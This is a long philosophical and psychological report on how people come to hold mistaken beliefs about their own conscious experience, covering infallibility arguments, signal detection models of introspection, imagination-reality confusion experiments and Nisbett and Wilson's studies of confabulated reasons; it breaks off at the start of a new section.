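# Mistaken Beliefs About One's Own Conscious Experience: How They Arise and Whether Science Can Explain Them

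## What introspection is and how a belief about experience can be wrong

Introspection is forming judgements about one's own current or very recent mental states in a way that other people cannot. Someone with a headache simply notices it, while everyone else has to ask or guess from the person's face. People constantly judge that a knee hurts, that they are picturing a beach, that the whole page in front of them looks sharp, or that they chose a shirt for its cut. They are usually very confident in these beliefs, but some are false, and specialists have argued about others for more than a century. Because nobody can inspect another person's experience directly, it is not obvious how anyone could show that such a belief is wrong, or how far a science of these mistakes could go.

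René Descartes, in the seventeenth century, and many later philosophers treated at least some introspective judgements as beyond error, whereas the first laboratory psychologists thought introspection was hard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) recounts that Wilhelm Wundt reportedly gave no credit to observers with fewer than 50,000 practice trials, and that Edward Titchener wrote a 1,600-page training manual. The two groups differed partly because they had different judgements in mind. It seems easier to judge that you are having a visual experience of redness than to judge whether one sensation is exactly twice as intense as another. The laboratories agreed on a good deal about the senses, but their trained observers could not settle whether people can think without mental images. By the 1910s the behaviourists, who wanted psychology to study stimulus and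 response, had turned against the whole method. In recent decades, scientists began using introspective reports again as they looked for the brain activity that accompanies consciousness.

### What counts as introspection

Few philosophers would call a process introspection unless it meets three conditions. First, it must aim at judgements about the mind, not about the outside world or the body. One can introspect whether one's arms feel crossed, but not whether they really are. Second, it must work only for one's own mind. A man who learns that he is angry by seeing his face in a mirror has not introspected, because anyone else in the room could have learned it the same way. Third, it must concern the present or the immediate past. A woman may know that she was thinking about Montaigne on yesterday's walk, but she can now introspect at most her vivid memory of having done so.

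Philosophers disagree about what else introspection requires. One disputed condition, which matters later in this report, is that introspection detects a state that already existed and does not create it.

In the cases that matter most here, people introspect conscious states. Conscious content is what a person is aware of at a given moment, such as the red of a mug, a sore knee, or the thought that the bus is late. Phenomenal consciousness is the felt character of having that content. Carruthers and Veillet point out in *The Phenomenal Concept Strategy* that being in pain feels a certain way, and so does looking at a red rose, smelling it, or touching the thorns. The usual way to put this, which comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, is that there is "something it is like" to be in such a state.

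Kidd (2014), in *The idols of inner-sense*, uses blindsight to illustrate phenomenal consciousness by contrast. People with blindsight deny that they see anything in part of their visual field. Yet when experimenters make them guess what is there, they guess correctly at rates well above chance, and some can handle objects they say they cannot see. Their brains detect the object, but on the standard reading there is nothing it is like for them to see it. That reading relies on the patients' reports that they see nothing, so one of the clearest illustrations of phenomenal consciousness already assumes that an introspective report is accurate.

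### Four ways to be wrong about a red mug

Suppose someone takes a red mug down from a shelf, puts it on the table and looks at it in good light. They correctly see what it is, what color it is and where it is. They can still hold at least four false beliefs about their own mind.

People may be wrong about why they did something. Someone might say they took the red mug because they like red, when they took it because it was at the right-hand end of the shelf. When the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers about their choice of stockings, the shoppers denied that the position of the stockings had influenced them.

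The person may be wrong about how much they are aware of. It seems to them that they see the kitchen around the mug in sharp detail too. Several philosophers and psychologists argue that visual experience is clear only across one or two degrees of visual angle, roughly a thumb's width at arm's length, and that this small clear region moves with the eyes. If that is right, the person's belief that they see the whole kitchen sharply is false, even though every object is where they take it to be.

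The person also has beliefs about what the experience is like. When asked how the red looks, they say it looks the same all over. But the side of the mug nearest the window looks paler to them than the side in shadow, and they haven't noticed. They correctly believe that the glaze is one colour, but they are mistaken about how it looks to them.

Finally, they may be wrong about what kind of thing experience is. Looking at the mug, they feel sure that this redness could not be a process in the brain. Papineau, in *Phenomenal and Perceptual Concepts*, calls this the "intuition of distinctness" and thinks it is false, while dualists, who hold that experience is something over and above the physical, think it is true. Illusionists go further than Papineau and deny that phenomenal consciousness exists, though they accept that it seems to. These views cannot all be correct, and introspection can't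 settle which one is.

Only two of the four, how much one is aware of and what it is like, are clearly matters for introspection in the strict sense. Nobody may be able to introspect the causes of a choice. If so, the person with the mug made up a plausible theory and mistook it for a memory of their reasons, rather than looking inward and misreading what they found. Beliefs about the nature of experience also go well beyond what anyone could introspect in a single moment. Still, both kinds of belief are sincere beliefs about one's own mind, and they can feel as immediate to the person who holds them as a belief about a pain.

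### From experience to report

A person goes through several steps before saying "it looks bright red to me". They first have the experience, then turn their attention to it. Several philosophers hold that this attention itself strengthens or enriches the experience. Attention also yields internal evidence, a signal in the brain that favors one answer over others. The person then classifies the experience under a concept they have, such as *red*, *bright* or *painful*, and reaches some degree of confidence in that classification. Finally, they report it with a sentence, a rating on a scale or a press of a button.

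This chain combines ideas from several theories. Alvin Goldman describes introspection as attending to a mental state and then sorting it into a category, much as people sort the objects they see. Jorge Morales adds that a vivid experience normally leads to a stronger and more accurate judgement than a faint one, just as a loud tone is easier to detect than a soft one. Eric Schwitzgebel doesn't accept a fixed sequence. He thinks people draw on whatever mental resources suit the occasion, with no single underlying process. The chain is still useful under his view because introspection can go wrong at each link, and the remedies differ. For example, more practice at noticing won't help someone whose categories are too coarse.

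An introspective error is a sincere false belief about one's own mental state. A communication error occurs after the person has formed a belief, either when they report it or when a listener interprets the report. If a volunteer in an experiment correctly judges that they saw a flash but presses the "no" key by accident, their report is false but their belief is true. Differences in how people use words can also make reports misleading, and are harder to notice. If two people watch a word flicker on a screen, and one reports a glimpse while the other denies it, they may have had different experiences. But one may use "glimpse" for noticing that something was there and the other only for making out a letter or two, in which case both may be right about what they experienced.

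Chalmers (2003), in *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief*, distinguishes two meanings of "a red experience": the quality that red objects typically cause in normal members of one's community, and the quality they typically cause in oneself. These are the same for nearly everybody, but they differ for a person whose red and green experiences have been swapped since birth. If that person says "I have had red experiences", the statement could be true in the private sense and false in the public one, and the speaker might never find out. The error comes from how the word refers to the experience, not from a failure of attention or discrimination.

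Insincerity is also different from mistaken belief. In surveys of racial attitudes, some people who deny a prejudice may not know they have it and others may not want to admit it, and researchers find it hard to tell these cases apart.

### The argument that some judgements cannot be wrong

Descartes noticed that a person can doubt whether there is a mug on the table, since they might be dreaming, but apparently cannot doubt that they *seem* to see one. He held that such thoughts, if clear and distinct, are true as well as beyond doubt. A judgement is indubitable if the person making it cannot doubt it, incorrigible if nobody else could show it to be false, and infallible if it cannot be false when someone makes it. These properties often occur together, but a belief that its owner cannot doubt and nobody else can refute might still be mistaken.

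Descartes's successors defended infallibility mostly by appealing to how hard it is to imagine being wrong about one's own pain, which is weak support. David Armstrong raised the standard objection that an experience and a judgement about it are distinct, so either could occur without the other. The experience normally causes the judgement, but a stroke or a neurosurgeon could break that link. According to Barz's *Infallibility, Acquaintance, and Phenomenal Concepts*, infallibility long seemed untenable, until a group of philosophers revived it around the turn of the millennium by denying Armstrong's premise. They held that some judgements are not distinct from the experience because they contain it.

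The simplest model is a thought about a thought. Nobody can judge "I am thinking of a banana" without thinking of a banana, so the judgement makes itself true. Papineau's earlier work applied the idea to experience, using terms of the form "the experience: —", in which the experience itself fills the blank. Balog (2012) likewise describes a "quotational" account in *Acquaintance and the Mind-Body Problem*. Just as we can talk about a word by putting it in quotation marks, we can think about a feeling by using the feeling itself, as when someone throws a frisbee and thinks "I have felt this in my shoulder before".

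In *Renewed Acquaintance*, Gertler (2012) asks readers to pinch themselves gently, attend to the sensation and judge that *this* felt quality is present in them now. The sensation fixes what "this" refers to and also makes up the way things seem to the person, so how the sensation is does not differ from how they take it to be.

Chalmers gives the most exact version. A person attends to the red quality of their experience of the mug, and that one act of attention gives them two ways of thinking about the quality. One is a bare pointer, "this quality, whichever it is" (E). The other is a concept that gets its content from the quality itself, so someone with a green experience would have formed a different concept (R). The person then judges that E = R, or loosely, that it is like *this*. The judgement has to be true because the same quality, picked out by the same act of attention, fixes both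 sides. Chalmers calls it a direct phenomenal belief. If the experience changes quickly, the content of R changes too, as though the concept had a slot that always holds the current quality.

Chalmers argues that E = R is not as empty as "this is this". Suppose Jill shows Jack her favourite shape, and Jack thinks "this shape is a circle". He has learned something, since it might have been a square. In the same way, E = R rules out the possibility that the quality is green. The reply is good, but it requires the concept R to have content of its own. For that, Chalmers relies on an assumption he states at the outset, that felt qualities exist and no physical or functional concept captures them. Illusionists reject that assumption, so the argument gives them no reason to change their minds.

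### Where the protection stops

The guarantee holds only while the concept takes its content from the very experience it describes. A person already has the concepts *red*, *pain* and *hot* from earlier occasions, and their content stays the same whatever the present experience is. A belief that uses them can therefore fail to match the experience, as Armstrong argued.

Gertler discusses a blindfolded student at a fraternity initiation who expects a razor at his throat. When someone touches him with an icicle, he cries out, apparently believing that he is in pain. Chalmers considers a similar case, in which someone who expects a burn briefly mistakes a cold sensation for a hot one. On his account, if that person also thinks "it is like this", that thought is true, and the only error is classifying the sensation as hot. He suspects that all the standard counterexamples to infallibility work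 this way. This defends infallibility for thoughts like "it is like this", but it accepts that people can misclassify their sensations, which is the kind of mistake that made the counterexamples interesting.

The guarantee doesn't cover comparisons either. Someone who looks at two red mugs side by side can form one protected thought about each colour and still be wrong that the two look the same, because the thought that they match draws on two separate acts of attention. Counting is also a kind of classification. A hen with 48 visible speckles may give a slightly different visual experience from a hen with 47, and hardly anyone could say which experience they were having. The guarantee also doesn't cover denials, because the thought "I am not having that experience" cannot get its truth from an experience that is absent. Papineau revised his model partly because people can think such thoughts,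 which they could not do if using the concept always required the experience or an imagined copy of it. And if an imagined copy can fill the blank as well as the experience itself, a filled blank doesn't prove that the person is having the experience rather than imagining it.

The judgement is also hard to put into words, because the protected concept lasts about as long as the experience and no public word expresses it. Giustina and Kriegel (2017), in *Fact-Introspection, Thing-Introspection, and Inner Awareness*, build their defence on this point. They separate introspecting one's hunger from introspecting *that* one is hungry, or that the hunger is mild. Only awareness *that* something is so uses concepts and can go directly into speech. They say arguments against the reliability of introspection apply to this conceptual kind and not to the plain awareness of hunger. They may well be right,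 but plain awareness asserts nothing, so it is hard to see what a mistake in it would be. An experimenter who asks for a word, a rating or a button press always gets a judgement that uses concepts.

Defenders of introspection now make modest claims for it, and they mostly say so. Gertler claims only that *some* introspective judgements, perhaps rather few, have the special tie to experience. She agrees with Schwitzgebel that how an experience feels can differ from how one is inclined to judge it. To bring the two together, she recommends extreme caution, which means setting aside every assumption about causes and categories and judging only what is left. A judgement made this way has one advantage over a perceptual judgement. Suspecting that a mad scientist is producing one's experiences undermines the belief that there is a table in the room, but not the belief that one feels *this*.

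Barz grants that a small class of judgements may be infallible but denies that any special contact with experience explains why. He argues that these judgements verify themselves because the conditions for making them include the conditions for their truth. If so, their infallibility is no evidence that people are good observers of their own minds.

Chalmers adds that people can be wrong about whether a given belief is protected from error. Someone may think they are just registering a quality when they are applying a concept they already had. He compares this with mathematics, where every true belief is in a sense infallible because it could not have been false, but this is little help to someone who cannot tell the true beliefs from the false ones. He thinks the protected beliefs may turn out to be recognisable as a group, but leaves the question open.

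## How an experience becomes a judgement and a report

If only a few judgements about experience are guaranteed to be right, it would help to know when the rest are likely to be right. Psychologists have the same problem with sight and hearing, and since the 1950s many have approached it with signal detection theory, which engineers first developed to assess radar. Morales applies the theory to introspection in *Introspection Is Signal Detection*. He assumes that introspection is a "garden-variety" capacity, which works well in some conditions and badly in others, and he wants one mechanism to explain both.

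### Evidence, sensitivity and criterion

A radar operator watches a screen for aircraft. The screen always flickers, and an aircraft adds some brightness to the flicker. The flicker alone can be brighter than a distant aircraft, so even a perfect operator will sometimes be wrong.

In signal detection theory, every observer is in the operator's position. On each occasion, the observer has some amount of internal evidence that something is there. Random noise in the world and in the nervous system makes that amount vary, and its values over many occasions form a bell curve. The curve for occasions when something is there is centred on a higher value than the curve for occasions when nothing is. The two curves usually overlap, and an amount of evidence in the overlap could have come from either kind of occasion.

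The observer therefore needs a cut-off, the criterion, and says yes whenever the evidence exceeds it. A yes is a hit if something was there and a false alarm if nothing was. Psychologists take the hit rate H (the share of "something" occasions that get a yes) and the false-alarm rate F (the share of "nothing" occasions that get one) and calculate two numbers:

Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Criterion: c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

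The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Sensitivity is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, so it is high when they barely overlap. The number c is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the peaks. It is positive for a cautious observer and negative for one who says yes readily.

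Morales gives the example of a man standing in a dark alley. One passer-by takes his face for a shadow and judges the alley empty. Another gets the same visual evidence but has heard that a robber is on the run, and judges that someone is there. The news changed the second passer-by's criterion but not their eyesight.

The same arithmetic works for pain. Suppose the evidence for pain has a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for no pain, 1 for faint pain and 3 for strong pain. Ruth and Omar have identical pains and evidence, but Ruth reports pain whenever the evidence exceeds 0.2, while Omar reports it only when the evidence exceeds 1.5.

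| | Reports pain when there is none | Reports a faint pain | Reports a strong pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth (criterion 0.2) | 42% | 79% | 99.7% |
| Omar (criterion 1.5) | 7% | 31% | 93% |

Ruth and Omar give nearly the same reports about strong pain but very different ones about faint pain. Omar doesn't hurt less than Ruth and is no worse at noticing pain, though a doctor might conclude either. For faint pain, both have a sensitivity (d′) of exactly 1, but Ruth's criterion for reporting pain (c) is −0.3 and Omar's is 1.0. With her lower criterion, Ruth reports most of her faint pains but also many pains she does not have.

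The table would look the same if Ruth and Omar shared one criterion and Ruth's evidence were 1.3 units higher on every occasion. Yes-or-no answers show only where the criterion lies relative to the evidence, so they cannot show whether a difference in answers comes from the criterion or the evidence. This limitation matters for nearly everything below.

### Pain as a signal

In perception, a bright light normally produces more internal evidence than a dim one. Morales treats introspection the same way, with the experience in place of the light. Each conscious experience has a degree of felt intensity, which he calls its mental strength. When a person attends to the experience, its strength produces an introspective response, which the person compares with a criterion. Judgements about strong pains are therefore accurate, while those about faint pains are often mistaken.

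None of these links holds every time. Tissue damage normally makes a pain stronger, but pain in a missing limb can be intense even though there is no tissue left to damage, and a person full of adrenaline may hardly feel a serious wound. Similarly, noise can cause a strong pain to produce a weak introspective response, or a weak pain to produce a strong one.

Morales gives the example of someone who wakes with a terrible toothache. When the dentist asks whether they are sure that it hurts, the question sounds absurd. An hour after strong painkillers, the ache is faint, and the patient honestly says that it has gone. On Morales's account the patient is mistaken, because the pain is still there but the response to it has fallen below the criterion. Another patient with the same faint ache knows from past toothaches that the tablets take hours to work. That patient accepts weaker evidence and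 judges, correctly but without much confidence, that the tooth still hurts. But a patient with a lower criterion will also report more pains that are not there.

With the numbers above, Omar and Ruth sometimes miss even a strong pain, Omar about one time in 15 and Ruth about one time in 400.

The hardest case is the opposite, a report of pain when, according to Morales, no pain is possible. A patient under a powerful local anaesthetic, who has always been afraid of dentists, hears the drill approach, yelps and reports an intense pain before anything has touched the tooth. Morales offers two explanations, which may both apply. Fear and the vibration of the instruments may have raised the introspective response until it resembled the response to a pain, or fear may have lowered the criterion so far that a trivial response was enough.

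A third explanation is that the patient did feel pain. Anaesthetic blocks signals from the tooth, but Morales accepts that people feel intense pain in limbs they no longer have. If pain can occur without any signal from the body part, a numb tooth does not prove that there was no pain. The model clearly describes what a false alarm about pain would be, but the dental case does not establish that anyone has had one.

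#### Attention changes what it examines

The philosopher Christopher Hill objected to comparing introspection with perception. He argued that looking at an object leaves it unchanged, whereas scanning a sensation may alter it. Morales accepts that introspecting can make a pain more intense or a mental image more vivid, but denies that this sets introspection apart. A thermometer slightly changes the temperature of what it measures, and attending to an object changes how it looks, so introspective processing should be compared with perceptual processing, which attention also alters.

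This reply defends the comparison well enough, but the admission limits what introspection can discover. Suppose attention raises Omar's faint pain from 1 to 1.5 on the scale above. He will report it half the time instead of 31% of the time, and he will be right whenever he does. But if he concludes that it hurt this much before he attended to it, he will be wrong. To learn how it felt before then, he would have to rely on memory, which introduces its own errors.

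#### Images and sights

Morales expects mental images to follow the same pattern. A vivid image of a red apple should yield more accurate and more confident judgements than a faint one. A vivid image need not be detailed, though. If a person vividly imagines a dim candle flame in a dark room, the image will have few details because the scene has few.

Processing a visual stimulus is different from experiencing it. Blindsight is usually interpreted as accurate processing without any experience. Peripheral vision may be the reverse, with weak processing and a strong experience. Someone who reports a rich view at the edge of vision may be describing their experience correctly but be wrong about how well their eyes perform there, although researchers disagree about whether the experience really is rich.

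### Confidence

People are also more or less confident in their answers. In signal detection theory, confidence depends on how far the evidence lies from the criterion. Researchers usually model a rating scale by adding two cut-offs, one on each side of the criterion. Evidence above the upper cut-off gives a confident yes, evidence below the lower one gives a confident no, and evidence between them gives an unsure answer.

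Suppose that on one occasion the evidence is 0.7. Ruth says that she is in pain, and Omar says that he is not. The evidence is 0.8 away from Omar's criterion and 0.5 away from Ruth's, so Omar is more confident. Yet if faint pain and no pain are equally common, evidence of 0.7 means a 55% chance of pain, so Omar is more likely than Ruth to be wrong.

Morales sets the confidence cut-offs much closer to the main criterion for introspection than for vision, so that most introspective judgements come out confident. He does this to match the common impression that introspection rarely goes badly wrong. Because he builds the high confidence into the model, it cannot count as evidence for the model. Dołęga, in *Models of introspection vs introspective devices*, also points out that Morales doesn't explain how a person sets these cut-offs. People may feel certain about their own minds for other reasons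 that have little to do with evidence.

Psychologists can check how well confidence tracks accuracy by working out what d′ would have produced a person's confidence ratings if the person had used all the evidence from the original decision. This value is called meta-d′. Dividing it by the actual d′ gives 1 if nothing was lost between the decision and the rating, and less than 1 if something was. *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality* (Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming, 2024) reports estimated ratios of roughly 0.4 to 0.7 in two experiments on spotting faint patterns. The volunteers had some idea of when they were right, but they used the evidence less well when rating their confidence than when answering.

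Confidence can also rise without any change in accuracy. Morales describes experiments with pairs of stimuli that have the same ratio of signal to noise but different overall energy. People are equally accurate with both, but they are more confident about the one with more energy, which also looks more intense to them. Morales thinks the greater intensity probably explains part of the higher confidence.

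One explanation is that people choose by comparing the evidence for each answer but base their confidence mainly on the evidence for the answer they chose. Suppose a pattern tilts left, and the evidence averages 2 for "left" and 1 for "right", each with independent noise of standard deviation 1. Someone who picks the answer with more evidence will be right 76% of the time. Doubling the averages and the standard deviation leaves accuracy at 76%. But if the person feels sure whenever the evidence for the chosen answer exceeds 3, they will feel sure 18% of the time before the doubling and 79% after it. They feel sure more often because they give too little weight to the evidence against their choice, which has also doubled.

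If introspection works in a similar way, a vivid experience could make someone more confident in how they classified it without making the classification more accurate.

### How the brain might infer that it is seeing

The model in *Awareness as inference in a higher-order state space* (Fleming, 2020) represents whether anything is there at a separate level, whereas so far "nothing there" has been one of the possible answers. In this model, the brain uses sensory evidence to estimate both what a thing is, such as an apple or an orange, and whether there is anything at all. The second estimate, which Fleming calls the awareness state, lies on a single scale from absent to present. He thinks it governs whether people report having seen something.

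Bayes' rule gives the calculation. The probability that something is present, given the evidence, is proportional to

P(present) × the sum, over every possible content, of P(content if present) × P(evidence if that content).

The sum matters because a person can be sure that they saw something without knowing what. The reverse is also possible. In one of Fleming's simulations, patterns of parallel stripes tilt left or right. Each tilt raises the average evidence for that tilt from 0.5 to 1.5, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. Suppose a pattern and no pattern were equally likely beforehand, as were the two tilts, and the evidence on one occasion is 0 for left and 1 for right. The probability that there was any pattern is then 41%, so the best report is "I saw nothing". But if there was a pattern, the probability that it tilted right is 73%. This person would deny seeing anything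 and still guess the tilt much better than chance, a little like a person with blindsight.

The awareness scale is asymmetric because there are countless ways of seeing something, but being unaware of a circle is much like being unaware of a square. Deciding that something is present therefore changes beliefs at the level below more than deciding that nothing is. Fleming suggests that this could explain the surge of activity across the frontal and parietal parts of the brain that scanners often record when people report seeing a stimulus. Another explanation, from global workspace theory, is that the brain is broadcasting the content widely.

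The two theories differ over what happens in the brain when people decide that nothing was there. In Fleming's model, the highest level should be as active for "absent" as for "present", whereas global workspace theory predicts little prefrontal activity for "absent". Fleming cites recordings from monkeys trained to report whether a faint shape had appeared. Separate groups of prefrontal neurons responded to the two decisions, with similar strength and timing. That fits his model, but the monkeys had to make an active decision in both cases, so the activity may reflect the decision rather than awareness.

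Fleming also has a thought experiment about a person in a dark room whose visual system is in exactly the same state whether their eyes are open or shut. In both cases, a sound signals that there may have been a faint flash. The person can be sure that they saw nothing only when their eyes are shut, so a belief about the state of their senses has affected their judgement about their experience.

He offers the model mainly as an account of reports. On a stronger reading, the inference helps to make a person aware, which is close to Hakwan Lau's idea that consciousness itself involves "signal detection on the mind". If the inference only produces the report, a person could have an experience and wrongly conclude that they did not. But if it helps to produce the experience, there may be no experience to be wrong about when its result is "absent".

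### When imagination passes for sight

People imagine turning a sofa in a doorway to find out whether it will fit. *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?* (Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea, 2026) explains why this risks confusing imagination with reality. The imagined sofa has to behave like a real one, so the brain needs everything it has learned from seeing and moving objects. The most efficient solution is to run the simulation in the perceptual system itself. The brain then has to tell which of that system's activity comes from the world, a task known as reality monitoring.

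In 1910 the psychologist Mary Cheves West Perky asked people to imagine objects on a wall while she secretly projected faint pictures of the same objects onto it. They all mistook the pictures for their own imagination.

This is hard to repeat in modern experiments, because volunteers who suspect that a picture may appear start looking for it. Dijkstra and Fleming (2023), in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, avoided this problem by testing each person once. Online volunteers imagined a tilted striped pattern while watching flickering visual noise, and rated how vivid the image was. On the tenth trial, a real pattern faded in until it was barely visible. It matched the imagined pattern for some people and tilted the other way for the rest. The experimenters waited until after this to ask whether there had been a pattern on the screen.

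They compared three models. If X is the evidence from the screen, V the strength of the imagery and α a weight, the evidence for a real pattern could be:

- X alone, if the brain keeps the two apart
- αX − V, if the brain discounts whatever it is imagining, as Perky's result suggests
- V + αX, if the two mix, with people judging the pattern real whenever the total passes a "reality threshold"

The analysis included 272 people. Of those with a matching pattern, 41% judged it real, compared with 25% of those with a mismatched one. Among people with a matching pattern, those who judged it real also rated their imagery as more vivid (3.12 on a five-point scale, against 2.16). Both results fit the idea that imagery and perception mix. Some volunteers might have rated the pattern on the screen instead of their imagery, so Dijkstra and Fleming repeated the study with no pattern at all. The people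 who wrongly reported one again rated their imagery as more vivid than those who didn't (2.8 against 2.29).

The comparison between 41% and 25% is weaker than it looks because Dijkstra and Fleming excluded 36 people who reported a pattern with the wrong tilt. In the mismatched group, that would include anyone who mistook the imagined pattern for a real one, so the 25% probably understates how often people in that group thought they had seen something. I would put more weight on the vividness results, which do not depend on this comparison.

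Among people who were imagining the same pattern that was shown, those who had reported more vivid imagery on the earlier trials were more likely to dismiss the real pattern as imagined. If everyone had the same threshold, stronger imagery should have made them less likely to dismiss it, because it would have added to the same evidence. Dijkstra and Fleming suggest that vivid imagers find it harder to place their threshold, which is plausible, but their model does not explain how anyone places it.

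#### Do people know that it is happening?

In the 2024 study, Dijkstra and colleagues told volunteers to look for a pattern, and in some blocks to imagine the same pattern while they looked. Imagining the pattern made people report it more often, whether or not it was there. It lowered the criterion c from 0.22 to 0.01 in the first experiment (102 participants) and from 0.35 to 0.23 in the second (111 participants), but did not improve sensitivity.

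Someone who knew that imagining had this effect should be less confident in a yes and more confident in a no. In the model, their confidence cut-offs would stay fixed while the main criterion moved. Participants' cut-offs instead appeared to move with the criterion, by about the same amount. Simple comparisons of the confidence ratings were less clear and showed no reliable effect in the first experiment. When asked afterwards, participants in the second experiment correctly said that imagining the pattern had made them more likely to report one. Their answers did not predict how large the effect had been for them, so they seem to have known the general rule without being able to apply it to a particular trial.

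Dijkstra and colleagues conclude that imagery changes perception itself, not just the decision. The ratings alone cannot prove this, because a person who had unknowingly lowered their criterion, and who judged confidence by how far the signal was from it, would give the same ratings. Brain scans offer some independent support. In *A neural basis for distinguishing imagination from reality*, Dijkstra, von Rein, Kok and colleagues (2025) found that judgements of reality depended on the combined strength of imagined and perceived signals in the fusiform gyrus, a region on the underside of the brain. They also found that fluctuations there predicted confusions between imagination and reality.

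Reeves (2026), in *Imagery*, disputes the claim that imagery makes things more visible. He calculated d′, a measure of sensitivity, from the published response rates of an earlier experiment by Dijkstra's group. At one intermediate contrast, imagining the matching pattern raised the hit rate from 55.5% to 62.2% and the false-alarm rate from 4.2% to 8.0%, so d′ fell slightly, from 1.87 to 1.72. Reeves is right that people did not become better at detecting the pattern. But his figures are compatible with mixing, because imagery that adds evidence on every trial, with or without a pattern, would raise both rates and leave d′ about the same.

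Reeves's comparison between laboratories is more troubling. In a classic study by Sydney Segal and Vincent Fusella, imagery cut d′ from 2.74 to 1.70, and he calculates that it made people more cautious, not less. He thinks imagery boosts a matching signal but also adds noise, which does more harm as the signal gets stronger. He also doubts that vividness can be the only cue to reality, since people can vividly imagine impossible objects and move their images at will. Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea now similarly say that richness of detail and a sense of control both help people tell imagination from reality, but that neither is enough alone.

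These experiments mostly show mistakes about where an experience came from. A volunteer who mistakes an imagined pattern for a real one may still be right about how strong the experience was and how it looked.

### Is there a single scale of intensity?

Morales's model requires experiences to differ in strength. In his dissertation, *The Strength of the Mind* (Morales Ladrón de Guevara, 2018), he makes the bolder claim that all conscious states, including pains, images, desires and thoughts, vary along a single dimension of felt intensity. He credits the insight to David Hume, who used "force and liveliness" to distinguish impressions, such as sensations and emotions, from ideas, their fainter copies in memory and thought.

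There is a little evidence for a common scale. Dijkstra and Fleming found three brain areas whose activity rose or fell with both the vividness of images and the visibility of pictures. A program trained to tell high from low ratings in one task could also do so in the other, but with only 52% to 53% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The study covered only vision and visual imagery, so it doesn't show whether the same scale extends to experiences such as toothache and desire.

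The idea also has trouble within a single sense. Morales treats the vividness of an image as the total of its brightness, clarity, detail, stability and feeling of presence. A bright, blurred image and a dim, sharp one might then have the same strength, even though a person could judge colour more easily in the first and shape more easily in the second. The total would not predict which judgements go wrong. Morales says that his model also covers telling a throbbing pain from a stabbing one, but that depends on how different the two pains feel, and two very strong pains may still be hard to tell apart.

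Despite these objections, a modest version of the claim is still plausible, that more intensity will often mean better judgements within one kind of experience and for one kind of question. Morales also has a fair answer to the worry that people know about intensity only through introspection, the capacity in question. Someone can misjudge the exact brightness of several lamps and still see correctly that they differ.

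### Detecting or interpreting

Dołęga argues that the model leaves open whether introspection finds something already there, even though the word "detection" suggests that it does. Introspection looks fairly direct if the important part is the introspective response, which the experience itself drives, but more like inference if the important part is setting a criterion and sorting the response into a category. Patients who use what they know about painkillers to decide whether a tooth still hurts are partly responding to the experience and partly inferring.

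Dołęga compares the model with an artificial neural network that has two parts. The first part learns a task, such as detecting a stimulus. The second compares the first part's input with its output and places a high or low bet on whether the answer was right. Its bets resemble human confidence, but it relies on signs of error rather than signal strength. Quite different mechanisms can therefore produce similar judgements, so a good fit to people's answers would not show which mechanism produced them.

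A more basic obstacle to applying the mathematics to introspection is that calculating d′ requires knowing on which occasions the signal was present. An experimenter knows when there was a pattern on the screen, but has no comparable record of when a volunteer was in pain. The figures for Ruth and Omar are stipulated, and measuring them would require an independent way of checking introspection. Morales himself says that he borrows the theory's insights more than its strict formulas.

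### A detector that fails completely

Sydney Shoemaker rejected the view that introspection is a detector, because any detector can break. If introspection were one, a rational person with all the right concepts could be in extreme pain and have no introspective access to it. Shoemaker called this self-blindness and considered it nonsense. He held that, given suitable background conditions, a rational person who is in a mental state necessarily believes that they are in it.

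Morales replies that partial self-blindness happens. He cites a study in which patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex did a visual task as well as other people, but their metacognitive efficiency (how closely their confidence tracked their accuracy) was about 50% lower. He also objects that Shoemaker's principle ignores intensity. The principle may sound right for extreme pain, but it is much less convincing for pain slight enough to overlook easily.

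The second point is stronger. The patients had trouble judging their own performance, which Morales admits is not quite the same as introspecting an experience, and none of them was entirely blind to an experience. Faint pains cast doubt on a principle that is supposed to hold for every mental state. Shoemaker could limit his claim to intense pain, though, and there the two sides disagree about what pain is. In the model, total self-blindness is a d′ of zero, meaning that the person would report pain equally often whether or not they had any. That makes sense only if a pain and the awareness of it are separate, as Armstrong held. If part of what makes extreme pain awful is that the sufferer is aware of it, then a person whose detector had failed completely would not be in extreme pain.

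## Wrong explanations of one's own choices

People's explanations of their choices are easier to check than their reports of pain, because experimenters have no independent record of when a volunteer is in pain. With choices, an experimenter can change one thing, such as the order of the goods on a table, and see whether people choose differently. If they do, the order influenced them, even if they later deny it.

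In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) used this method to argue that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. The article became one of the most cited works on introspection, and researchers still design experiments to defend or refute it.

### Stockings and detergent

Nisbett and Wilson found their best-known result by accident, during a failed attempt to influence shoppers by changing the smell of clothes. Posing as consumer researchers, they asked 378 passers-by which of four different nightgowns was the best quality, and 52 others which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was. People heavily favoured the rightmost item, and they chose the rightmost stockings almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewers asked about it directly, virtually everyone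 denied that it had mattered, and most looked worried by the question.

Nisbett and Wilson were not sure why position had this effect. Perhaps shoppers looked along the row from left to right and, out of habit, put off choosing until they had seen most of it.

A shopper who praised the weave of one pair was describing a difference that did not exist. It is harder to tell which shoppers were wrong about whether position affected their choice. Someone who chose the leftmost pair and denied that its position had helped was probably right, and some of those who chose the rightmost pair would have picked it wherever it was placed. Nisbett and Wilson concede that people may have denied being influenced by position to avoid looking foolish.

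In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered questions such as "name a detergent". Some of the pairs contained a hidden cue. Learning "ocean–moon", for instance, made people more likely to answer "Tide". Across eight such cues, the frequency of the expected answer rose from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the word pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box. When the experimenters asked about the word pairs, about a third said that these had probably had an effect.

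That third is weaker evidence of error than it seems. If 10% of people say "Tide" without a nudge, about half of those who said it after the nudge would have said it anyway, and they were right to deny an influence. But the students' reports of an influence did not track the actual influence well. For each target word, Nisbett and Wilson divided the number of people who reported an influence by their estimate of how many had been influenced. The result ranged from 0 to 244%, so for some words nobody noticed a real influence, and for others far more people reported one than had been influenced.

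### What outsiders guess

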